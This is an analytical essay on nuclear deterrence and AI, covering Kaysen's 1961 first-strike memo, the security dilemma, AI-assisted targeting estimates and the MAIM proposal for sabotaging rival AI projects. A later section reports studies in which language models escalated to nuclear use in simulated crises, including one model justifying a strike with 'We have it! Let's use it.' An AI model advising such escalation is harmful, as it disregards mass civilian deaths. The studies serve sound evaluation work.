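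Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working for Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote the memorandum *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* on 5 September 1961. He asked whether carrying out the existing war plan was a sensible next step after the defeat of a few divisions in Germany, and whether the President would "be ready to take it". He proposed planning for a much smaller first strike, limited to the Soviet forces that could reach the United States.

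The official assessments of SIOP-62 usually left out American and allied casualties, which make up most of *R* and *H*. Officials expected at least 16 million casualties in the United States alone. Kaysen objected that planners measured success by whether the Soviet side lost more. By that measure, the United States would have won a war in which it lost 30% of its people and the communist countries lost 60%. He also criticised the assessments for giving one set of results instead of a range.

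His own estimates did give a range. The small strike would probably kill not much more than 500,000 people in the Soviet Union, and perhaps fewer than a million. But the number of Soviet weapons that survived it and hit their targets "could vary from zero to something approximating the full force", which he put at 1,000 to 2,000 megatons. A strike that eliminated 99% of the Soviet explosive power would still leave 10 to 20 megatons, and a few megatons on American cities could kill 5 to 13 million people, because so many lived in New York and Chicago.

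Kaysen's estimate of Soviet deaths depended much more on things the United States could control than his estimate of American deaths did. An attacker can choose its targets and how high its bombs explode. The American toll depended on which Soviet weapons survived, whether people reached shelter, and what Soviet leaders decided to do next.

Kaysen hoped to influence that last decision. The United States would spare Soviet cities, keep most of its forces in reserve, and tell Khrushchev that the cities would remain safe if he did not attack American ones. The plan relied on Soviet self-deterrence. Kaysen admitted that it was "a matter of speculation" whether these incentives would be strong enough or arrive in time.

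### What Kennedy's advisers made of it

On 19 September, General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military adviser, gave Kennedy a summary and forwarded a list of Kennedy's questions in his *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*. Kennedy asked whether he could stop an attack if the enemy surrendered, and what would happen if he launched the bombers on a false alarm. Kaysen had warned that recalling them would leave the force weaker for hours, so officials might refuse to believe that the alarm was false. This kind of accident makes Schelling's threat both frightening and dangerous.

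Kennedy also asked about the medium-range missiles that a small strike would leave facing Europe. Striking them too might make the attack too large to keep the advantage of surprise. An intelligence estimate of 21 September, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, put the number of launchers at 250 to 300 for these missiles and 10 to 25 for missiles that could reach the United States. European allies would therefore have been exposed to most of the missiles that a small strike left intact.

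Officials disagreed even about the smaller number. The head of Air Force intelligence thought that the Soviet Union had about 50 long-range launchers. If he was right and a strike destroyed 25, the other 25 could have fired about 175 megatons, assuming, as Kaysen did, seven megatons per missile. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers, told Kennedy on 20 September that the United States had useful photographs of only a tenth of the Soviet Union. Those photographs showed 20 launch pads, so he thought there might be many times more elsewhere. Taylor and General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disputed both his estimate of the coverage and his conclusion.

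Power nevertheless said that the United States should strike first if general nuclear war was inevitable, presumably after finding the essential targets. His position is consistent with the model, because certain war makes the gain from striking first very large. Its weakness is that nobody could have verified that war was inevitable.

Burr (2001) recounts in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* that Lemnitzer defended SIOP-62 in October and tacitly rejected Kaysen's alternative, so Kennedy still had no option smaller than a massive attack. Lemnitzer did not object to striking first, which was already part of American planning. He argued against flexibility because American forces might not survive long enough to be used selectively. Nitze opposed limited nuclear options over Berlin because he expected the Soviet Union to back down in the face of superior American strength.

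Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October, so Kennedy never had to choose. According to a summary of GBH's *Interview with Carl Kaysen, 1986*, Kaysen said that he and his colleagues had never urged the strike and only wanted to see what such a plan would look like.

The episode fits the model in that Kennedy had little basis for expecting a gain when the possible retaliation ranged from nothing to almost everything. It is weaker evidence that uncertainty held him back. The record of his meeting with Power contains no discussion of the small strike, and Burr describes Kennedy as more interested in avoiding nuclear war than in improving the plans for one.

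### If AI makes the estimates better

More accurate estimates would make a first strike more likely in some cases and less likely in others. Suppose the leader in the worked example faces a 5% chance of being attacked. Striking would then save an expected 4 million lives and lose an expected 1.6 to 7 million. The leader should wait if an AI system correctly estimates that the loss is near the top of that range, and strike if it is near the bottom.

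In 1961, new intelligence led to a sharp cut in the estimate of Soviet long-range missiles. A small American first strike was conceivable partly because those missiles seemed so few, but the lower estimate also made the administration more confident in its deterrent. In October, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric hinted publicly at how much Washington knew and said that any Soviet move that triggered American retaliation would be "an act of self-destruction". Even with the new intelligence, the Air Force kept its higher estimate.

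AI could also weaken self-deterrence. If it showed that a small retaliation would not damage the victim's own harvests, the threat to retaliate would become more credible. The victim would also have a reason to plan a small retaliation in advance if AI showed that a large one would cause famine at home.

### If AI only makes them look better

In the example, the AI might estimate that the strike would destroy 99% of the 600 warheads. By that estimate, six would survive and on average about one would get through. Expected deaths, including the risk of famine, would be no more than 2.2 million, well below the 4 million lives that the leader hopes to save. If the strike actually destroyed 90%, expected deaths could reach 13 million.

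If the AI wrongly predicts that a strike would fail, it does much less harm than if it wrongly predicts success, because the leader waits and can reassess the next day. A leader who strikes because the AI wrongly predicted success learns of the error only when the other side retaliates.

A leader's false belief that it can disarm its rival is also likely to lead to more deaths than a real ability to do so. If one side could disarm the other and both knew it, the weaker side might give way without a war, as on Pimpale's second path. If the leader is mistaken, the rival correctly believes that it can retaliate and sees no reason to make concessions, and the leader then attacks a state that can still hit back.

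Neither side can easily correct the mistake. The rival does not know what the AI has reported, and even if it did, it could not disprove the report without revealing where its weapons are. It can warn publicly that its forces would survive, but the other side cannot tell whether the warning is true or a bluff.

Even an AI that is usually right gives less assurance than it seems to. Suppose that, before its AI reports, an attacker has a 5% chance of having located every enemy weapon. The AI reports complete success 99% of the time when the attacker has found them all, and 10% of the time when it hasn't. After such a report, the chance that the attacker has found them all is only about 34%. The 10% figure is a guess, because the attacker cannot check the AI's performance against weapons the attacker doesn't know about.

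The danger grows if leaders keep looking for an opportunity to strike. If a strike would actually destroy 90% of its targets, and each monthly assessment has an independent 2% chance of wrongly reporting near-total success, the chance of at least one such report within ten years is about 91%. In practice the errors would not be independent, and a sensible leader would ask why one report was so different from the others. But a leader who already wanted to strike might treat it as a brief opening.

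An AI system's stated confidence does not solve the problem, because software that an opponent has fooled can be wrong with high confidence, as Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019. Deception is most likely to produce such errors in the count of a rival's hidden weapons, where they would do the most damage to a first strike's chances of success.

A state can also be wrong about its rival's AI. Horowitz and colleagues think new military technology is more likely to make disarming strikes seem possible than to make them possible. A government that wrongly believes its forces are exposed may take precautions that alarm its rival and start the spiral that Schelling described in 1958.

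Kaysen's complaint about the assessments of SIOP-62 also applies here. A leader told only that 30 warheads would survive might accept that risk. The same leader might refuse if also told of a one-in-ten chance that the search method had failed and that 300 would survive. The average number of surviving warheads would rise from 30 to 57, but the leader would also know that the strike might leave half of the rival's arsenal intact.

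## Whether leaders seek security, and whether that makes deterrence reliable

Estimates of damage matter only to a leader who minds the damage. Confidence in nuclear deterrence usually rests on the assumption that leaders do mind:

1. Leaders want their state and their regime to survive.
2. Attacking a country with a second-strike capability would threaten both.
3. Leaders will therefore not attack such a country.

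The first premise requires only that leaders want to stay alive and in power, not that they are kind or peaceful. But this makes deterrence reliable only if holding back is safer than attacking, and a leader who expects to be disarmed in a few years may doubt that it is.

### The security dilemma

The political scientists Robert Jervis, Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd studied how states behave when they cannot know each other's motives. A security-seeking state wants to keep what it has and would not expand if it were safe. A greedy state would expand even if nobody threatened it, because it wants territory, wealth or influence for their own sake. The two can look alike to other states because both buy missiles.

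Steps one state takes to protect itself can therefore make others feel less safe, which is called the security dilemma. In the table, two security-seeking states, A and B, each decide whether to build new weapons. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, but if B arms, A does better by arming too. If *q* is the chance that B will hold back, A expects 4*q* from holding back and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from arming, so A should hold back only if *q* is at least two-thirds. A greedy state might get 5 from arming alone, and would then arm whatever the other side did. So if A thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B is greedy, A arms, even if B wants only safety. B then sees A's new weapons and becomes more suspicious.

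Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If a state that holds back alone can still defend itself, and so gets a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0, a one-in-three chance that the other side will also hold back is enough to justify holding back. Kydd and Glaser added that a security-seeking state can reassure its rival by doing something a greedy state would be unwilling to do, such as giving up weapons that are useful mainly for attack.

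Missile submarines used to reassure rivals because they protected their owner, and in the 1980s most of their warheads were too inaccurate to threaten silos. A network of AI sensors that tracks a rival's submarines gives no such reassurance. A government might build one only to limit the damage in a war it hopes to avoid, but to the rival it would look the same as preparation for a first strike.

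### A reason to attack now

A preventive attack is one a leader makes now because they expect the balance of power to worsen. It differs from pre-emption, in which the leader thinks the rival is about to strike. A security-seeking leader can have a preventive motive without wanting anything belonging to the rival.

Suppose a leader fears that a rival will be able to disarm the country within ten years, and considers this as bad as losing 50 million lives. If the leader attacked now, retaliation would kill 10 million people, and the attack would have a 50% chance of stopping the rival's rise. Attacking is worthwhile on this reckoning if the leader thinks the chance of being disarmed is above 40%, or above 20% if the attack were certain to work. The rival's second strike still discourages an attack, but the leader now weighs the 10 million deaths it would cause against the danger of being disarmed.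 The first premise of the argument makes this problem worse, because a leader who cares more about the state's survival will consider being disarmed a greater loss.

Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that superintelligent AI would have this effect soon, because policymakers have no experience of it and may dismiss it as science fiction, and because the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis even if the fear were unfounded.

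American deliberations over China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s give some idea of how strong the preventive motive is in practice. American officials expected China to build a nuclear bomb and considered stopping it by force. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. The following year Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and that a strike might miss undiscovered facilities. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

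The planner was right to worry about missing something. American analysts had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, which came from a different plant. Bombing the plutonium plant might have started a war without delaying the test.

The second case began in March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. China had tested a hydrogen bomb two years earlier but had few ways of delivering one. Over the next few months Moscow hinted that it might attack Chinese nuclear sites, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing in October, the month border talks opened. The Soviet Union never attacked, and it is still unclear whether it seriously intended to.

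In both cases a much stronger state had a motive for preventive war but held back, so the motive alone does not make war likely. American officials held back mainly because they thought the danger was small. Soviet leaders might have failed to destroy China's few weapons, and they risked a long land war against the world's most populous country.

Neither case closely matches a state that fears losing its second strike to a rival's AI. However many bombs China built in the 1960s, the United States could have misjudged Chinese intentions and still kept an overwhelming ability to retaliate. A government whose submarines were about to become visible would not have that margin for error. But it would have to attack a rival that was pulling ahead of it, which is harder and more dangerous than attacking a country that has yet to build its first bomb.

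### Waltz and Sagan

Even when a leader has no preventive motive, deterrence works only if the leader has reasonably accurate information about how the rival could retaliate, controls the country's own forces, and values what the rival threatens to destroy.

Kenneth Waltz, an influential international relations theorist, thought that nuclear weapons made the first condition easy to meet. In conventional wars, leaders can persuade themselves that they will win quickly and with few losses. Nuclear weapons make that mistake much less likely, since leaders need only what Waltz called "easy calculations of what one country can do to another". They do not have to know how many warheads would survive a first strike, as long as a few might. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, traces how this led Waltz to conclude that the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states "approaches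 zero", and that the spread of nuclear weapons could make the world more stable.

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who debated Waltz in print, replied that nuclear weapons are handled by large military organisations rather than by leaders, and that these organisations have their own routines, interests and reasons to hide mistakes. Officers may be more likely than civilians to favour preventive war, as General Power's advice to Kennedy in 1961 suggests. Left to themselves, they may also deploy forces that cannot survive an attack, which was Wohlstetter's complaint about American bombers. Complicated systems also have accidents that nobody foresaw.

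One of Sagan's examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at nearby bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and gave the signal for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots thought war had begun, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

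Waltz and Sagan were partly answering different questions. Waltz's theory is about what leaders will choose, while Sagan's is about whether their organisations will carry out the choice. The absence of nuclear war fits both theories. More than one state has had nuclear weapons since August 1949, about 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% each year, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would still have been about 46%. The record rules out a very high risk, but it is consistent with both Waltz's near-zero risk and one that most people would find intolerable.

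Nuclear weapons have also not prevented smaller fights. China attacked Soviet troops in 1969 although the Soviet Union could have destroyed its cities, and Pakistan sent soldiers into Indian-held Kargil in 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons. Neither clash became a nuclear war, which fits Waltz's view, but in each one the kind of organisation Sagan described had another chance to make a mistake.

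AI complicates the calculations that Waltz thought were easy. Rendall and colleagues observe that governments cannot count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could each conclude that they were ahead. In the late 1950s, the United States misjudged the balance even of countable weapons, when it believed there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

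Zatsepina adds that states mean different things by deterrence. Western governments usually mean preventing an attack. In Russian doctrine, deterrence is a continuous effort, in peace and war, that combines military and non-military pressure. Zatsepina describes the Russian tradition as favouring coercive signals, ambiguity and early escalation. Software built around one of these ideas might misinterpret the other side's actions even if it worked as its designers intended. For example, if Russia raised its alert level as a warning, the software might classify this as preparation for an attack. This is plausible, but Zatsepina is arguing about concepts and makes no claims about what AI Russia actually uses in its nuclear forces. More transparency about doctrine would help, although a state that relies on ambiguity has little reason to offer it.

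### Do leaders mind killing civilians?

The third condition concerns leaders' values. Pimpale writes that American and Soviet leaders both had serious humanitarian reservations about starting a nuclear war, partly because fallout from even a perfect attack on weapons would have killed tens of millions of people. A leader who feels the nuclear taboo strongly may choose not to attack even an opponent that cannot retaliate.

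Surveys of the American public give little support to the idea of a strong nuclear taboo. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave survey respondents different versions of a story to find out when they would support a nuclear strike. They found that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and that its views depended largely on how useful the weapons would be. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. A majority prioritized protecting American troops and achieving the country's war aims, even if that meant killing millions of foreign civilians with nuclear weapons.

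These results are disturbing, but they are weak evidence about leaders. Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers and do not have to live with having given the order. The scenarios also state as fact things a real president would be unsure about, such as whether the strike would end the war. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that the earlier experiments used fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. They instead tested reactions to Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of why states have not used nuclear weapons, accepts that the evidence for weak public norms is impressive but calls the research theoretically problematic. Officials also may not think like the public. In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments on automated threats, members of the British parliament and ordinary citizens gave noticeably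 different answers.

The Iran survey also does not test deterrence, because Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It suggests that moral aversion might not protect a country that lacks a second-strike capability. If so, a reliable second-strike capability would be more important, and an AI system that seemed to remove it would be more dangerous.

### Automation and the value of civilians

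Leaders may protect their own civilians because they care about them, or because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that automation could remove the second reason. If machines ran the factories and fought the wars, and the leaders themselves were safe from the consequences, they could trade their people's safety for strategic gains. The paper expresses more concern that such leaders would take greater risks short of war, such as seizing resources or negotiating at the brink of war, than that they would start a nuclear war to win it.

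This would weaken deterrence. Suppose, for example, that retaliation would kill 6 million people, and that a leader values what an attack could win as much as 2 million lives. A leader who gives those deaths their full weight will not attack, but one who gives them a quarter of that weight counts them as 1.5 million and will attack, even though the rival's submarines are as able to retaliate as before.

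The rival could instead threaten targets such as the leaders themselves, their armed forces or the data centres on which an automated economy would depend. In 1980 the Carter administration put more emphasis on threatening the Soviet leadership and military, partly because it thought Soviet leaders valued these more than they valued ordinary citizens. But a force that can destroy command bunkers and weapons looks much like a first-strike force, so building one would make the security dilemma worse.

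There is not much evidence that the problem will arise. No state has automated its economy far enough to do without its people, and many leaders have families, voters or consciences. Callous talk is also a poor guide to behaviour. In 1957 Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow that if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain. In 1969, when the Soviet Union threatened him, his government dispersed its leaders and agreed to talk. The argument is more worrying when applied to an autocracy several decades into automation than to any present government.

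### Language models in simulated crises

A government might also take advice from software that has no civilians of its own at risk. Researchers have tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they play or advise national leaders.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the first widely discussed experiment, tested five models, all now long out of date. In each run, copies of one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Every model showed some escalation, and sudden jumps were hard to predict. Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which had not been through safety training and once justified a nuclear strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." For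 the four models that had been through safety training, the share was at most 0.21%.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replied that users can control much of this behaviour. They ran a similar game with one small model and told it to write down ways to de-escalate before each move. Average escalation scores fell by 57%, and nuclear attacks disappeared. The countries still became more hostile over the 14 days. The technique also depends on a user who wants restraint, and it could presumably make a model escalate more if the user wanted that instead.

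In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play 21 nuclear crisis games. On each turn, each side announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for use on or near the battlefield) in every game except a 40-turn one that GPT-5.2 played against itself. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

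| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a player's move with a more violent one to simulate accidents. GPT-5.2 would have looked safe if it had been tested only in open-ended games, where it lost every game against the other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. In games with a known final turn, it always used nuclear weapons and won three-quarters of the time.

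Payne found that the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. In every game about a shift in power between a rising and a declining state, the models reasoned that they should act preventively, before the balance moved against them.

That last result is less striking than it sounds, because some of the instructions told the players that the opportunity might not come again. The models were also playing to win a game in which simulated deaths had no consequences for them. Payne had no human players in the same game, and instead compared the models with the historical record, in which no leader has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between nuclear powers. The experiment shows that these models could argue fluently for nuclear escalation and act on those arguments,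 but it cannot show how a person would have played.

A much larger test gave less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, although some recommended nuclear threats in more than a fifth of their answers. Taken together, the models recommended nuclear threats or use most often when advising North Korea (31%) and least often when advising the United States (about 10%). Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

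Part of the contrast with Payne comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players deciding on each turn. If each of those 32 decisions independently had a 2% chance of leading to nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it. The rest of the contrast probably comes from the set-up, since Jensen and colleagues asked for a single piece of advice, whereas Payne's models faced an opponent who kept raising the stakes.

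Both tests involve some fear of what the other side might do. Touchent (2026) removed that fear in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons and no way to retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the instructions never mentioned civilians or morality. In one version the country was already certain to win, so a strike gained it nothing. Four models still launched in every English-language run of that version, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

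Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of those runs, so Touchent could compare runs with and without a launch. When the model's written reasoning contained moral terms, such as references to civilians or genocide, it launched in 1 of 13 runs. Without them, it launched in 11 of 17. When the question was in Japanese, the model never launched. The samples are small, and moral language may accompany restraint without causing it. But the models that launched every time showed no sign of a taboo. If a government relied on one of them for advice, only the opponent's ability to retaliate would restrain it, and Payne's results suggest that even this might not be enough.

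### Would leaders hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that such experiments test something that will not happen, because no leader would give up the most important decision of a lifetime to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgment. Proposing this in a democracy would end a career, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Autocrats are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a nuclear launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese armed forces found none for nuclear decisions. Armed forces also have less use for AI in nuclear war than in conventional war, because most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

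This argument is persuasive about the formal decision to launch. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. Horowitz, counting more strictly, lists four. However, the commentary dismisses AI's role in advising leaders too quickly. As Shanahan warned, AI can shape a president's briefing without the president knowing.

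The commentary itself predicts that AI will raise the risk of war by fuelling arms races, causing misjudgments and guiding new missiles that cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. It also notes that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers had days to discard their early and most dangerous proposals. If software drafted the first proposal, its content could depend partly on chance. Jensen and colleagues put each escalation question to the same model five times, and for 24% of the questions the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations.

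## Deterring a rival's AI programme by threatening sabotage

A state that expects a rival's AI to expose its submarines can try to protect the submarines or try to stop the AI. Protecting them means countering each new sensor or weapon the AI helps to build. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the larger danger is the AI itself, because a country with far better AI could keep inventing weapons faster than others could respond. Sabotaging one project might then look easier than countering everything it produces.

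A state would threaten sabotage out of fear that its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and even a security-seeking leader can have this fear. The rival could promise not to abuse its lead, but, as Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, it is hard to think of a promise that would still bind a country once nobody else could enforce it.

The size of the lead probably matters more than reaching any particular level of ability. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine that a country with level 30 AI might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A country that is close behind, or that can steal its rival's models, therefore has much less reason to attack. Delaney also distinguishes an advantage that lets a country win from one that lets it win with negligible losses. If China kept even a few working missiles, the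 United States might be able to defeat it but would risk losing cities, so China would have less to fear.

### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced mutual assured AI malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. They predict that states will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, and they recommend that governments make the resulting standoff more stable.

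The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading a model while it is in training;
2. open cyberattacks on the project;
3. physical attacks on data centres;
4. wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting low gives the target a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that current AI projects are easy targets. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and few suppliers make the best chips.

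Several measures are meant to keep the standoff from turning into a war. States would tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would accept inspections, perhaps with AI helping the inspectors, and checks on where chips are. They would avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout, and would build them away from cities.

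Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the proposal assumes states care most about survival and security. But even a leader who cares only about survival could reasonably decide for or against sabotage, because sabotage can endanger survival too. Suppose a leader believes there is a 30% chance that a rival's project will end in the subjugation of the leader's country, and sabotage would halve that chance. If the leader considers nuclear war equally bad, sabotage is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of nuclear war by less than 15 percentage points.

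### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven conditions behind nuclear deterrence and finds that AI clearly meets none of them. The table covers the main differences.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Retaliation that makes an attack not worth it | Sabotage that makes a project fail |
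| Timing | After an attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Trigger | A nuclear attack, which is a single event | Progress in research, which is gradual |
| Visibility | Sensors can detect missile launches | Rivals can see data centres but not always the research inside |
| Attribution | Usually clear | Possibly very difficult |
| Chance that the threatened action works | Very high | Unknown |

The difference in timing has the largest consequences. A state with a secure second strike can wait, because it can still retaliate after being attacked. A state that relies on sabotage must act while the rival's project is still vulnerable, possibly before anyone knows whether the project is dangerous. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, in which stability existed because neither side could gain by striking first.

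Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are holding MAIM to the wrong standard, and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which aim to prevent rather than punish. They also argue that sabotage works whether or not the victim knows who did it. The damage is the same either way, but an anonymous threat is weaker, because a government that does not know who wrecked its training run does not know whose demands to meet, and may blame the wrong country.

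David Abecassis makes a related objection in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). Deterrence by denial convinces a rival that an action will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that retaliation would outweigh the gains even if the action succeeded. Denial is usually less likely to cause escalation, but it must be close to certain when the potential gain is enormous. If a government values dominance at 1,000 and the project costs 10, the project is worth attempting unless sabotage would stop it more than 99% of the time. If sabotage only delays the project, a determined government has even less reason to give up. Abecassis concludes that the threat would probably have to include wider punishment, which is much more dangerous.

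Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop the project. The rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose slower, safer research methods. If it carried on despite repeated warnings, other states would learn that its intentions were hostile. That last inference is doubtful, because a frightened government might also protect its project and refuse inspections.

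### Red lines and hidden research

Proponents' usual example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human help. Wildeford and Delaney object that a country could approach this point in steps too small to justify an attack. If AI did half of a laboratory's research today and its share rose by two percentage points a month, full automation would take just over two years, and no month would look very different from the one before. Rendall and colleagues think AI's current role in writing software for AI research is arguably an early stage of this process.

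Waiting for full automation risks leaving too little time to act. Abecassis calls this about as late as a state could react, and others have suggested that the recursion might produce overwhelming capabilities within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years, which would leave time for sabotage. They also say a red line doesn't have to be exact. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid to test the threat.

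A vague threat is better suited to deterring an attack than to deterring research. Nobody has an everyday reason to disable another country's power grid, so a peaceful rival loses nothing by avoiding whatever the threat might cover. AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate their research, and they would not know from a vague threat where to stop.

Even a clear red line would be hard to monitor. According to MIRI, developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model can gain abilities after its main training has finished. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge these abilities from a distance. Wildeford and Delaney add that states might hide data centres or spread the work among many sites.

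Proponents expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, which would provide better information about their AI programmes. Abecassis finds this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack when a rival crosses a line if it needs the inspections to know whether the rival has crossed it. The state could threaten something else until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would have reason to resist.

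Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that spying would provide some information. Intelligence agencies are keen to watch a rival's AI companies, whose security is poor. But predicting where a laboratory's research will lead is harder than finding out what the laboratory is doing. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that the current kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. They could know accurately what American researchers are doing and still not recognise it as a threat.

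Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned in an early critique that each side would watch the other's AI with near-paranoia. Mazarr's later essay quotes the phrase "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" to describe this. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad information could lead to war, but say the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That seems only partly right, because although governments would worry about each other's AI anyway, a declared policy of attacking it would give them a reason to prepare attacks and to expect them.

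### How much sabotage would slow a project

Cyberattacks look like the least dangerous way to slow a project, but they may not do much damage. Abecassis cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's Natanz plant, affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If someone corrupts a model's training, developers can go back to a saved copy. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. The players invent many of the technical results, so this is weak evidence about real sabotage, but it shows how a long standoff might look.

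Physical attacks could destroy more, but their effect would depend on how quickly the country could replace its chips. Suppose its suppliers plan to deliver enough chips each year to double its computing power. An attack that destroyed 90% of its chips but didn't disrupt those deliveries would leave it about ten months behind schedule after one year, and only about two months behind after three. Attacking the chip factories as well would prolong the delay, but many of the most important ones are in Taiwan, so this might start a second conflict.

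A state that expects sabotage can also protect its project. Wildeford and Delaney mention underground data centres and training spread over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a leading project could use its own AI to find and repair security flaws, which might eventually defeat even a well-resourced government's hackers. Missiles would then be the only remaining threat, so better protection could make a crisis more dangerous by removing milder options.

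Proponents reply that protection is slow and expensive, and that a state would fall behind while it built bunkers. They also want states to agree not to fortify their projects. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, which is designed to keep out the best-resourced governments. A company could stop short of that level and still keep out most criminals, but it would remain vulnerable to some foreign governments, including any that wanted to steal the model. Few companies would choose that without an order from their own government.

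The most persuasive technical objection, made by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that researchers can find more efficient ways to train AI without large clusters of chips, and bombing data centres would not undo their discoveries. If the chips needed for a given result halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 today would need about 3,000 in five years, which would be much easier to hide. Sabotage could therefore delay AI but probably not stop it permanently.

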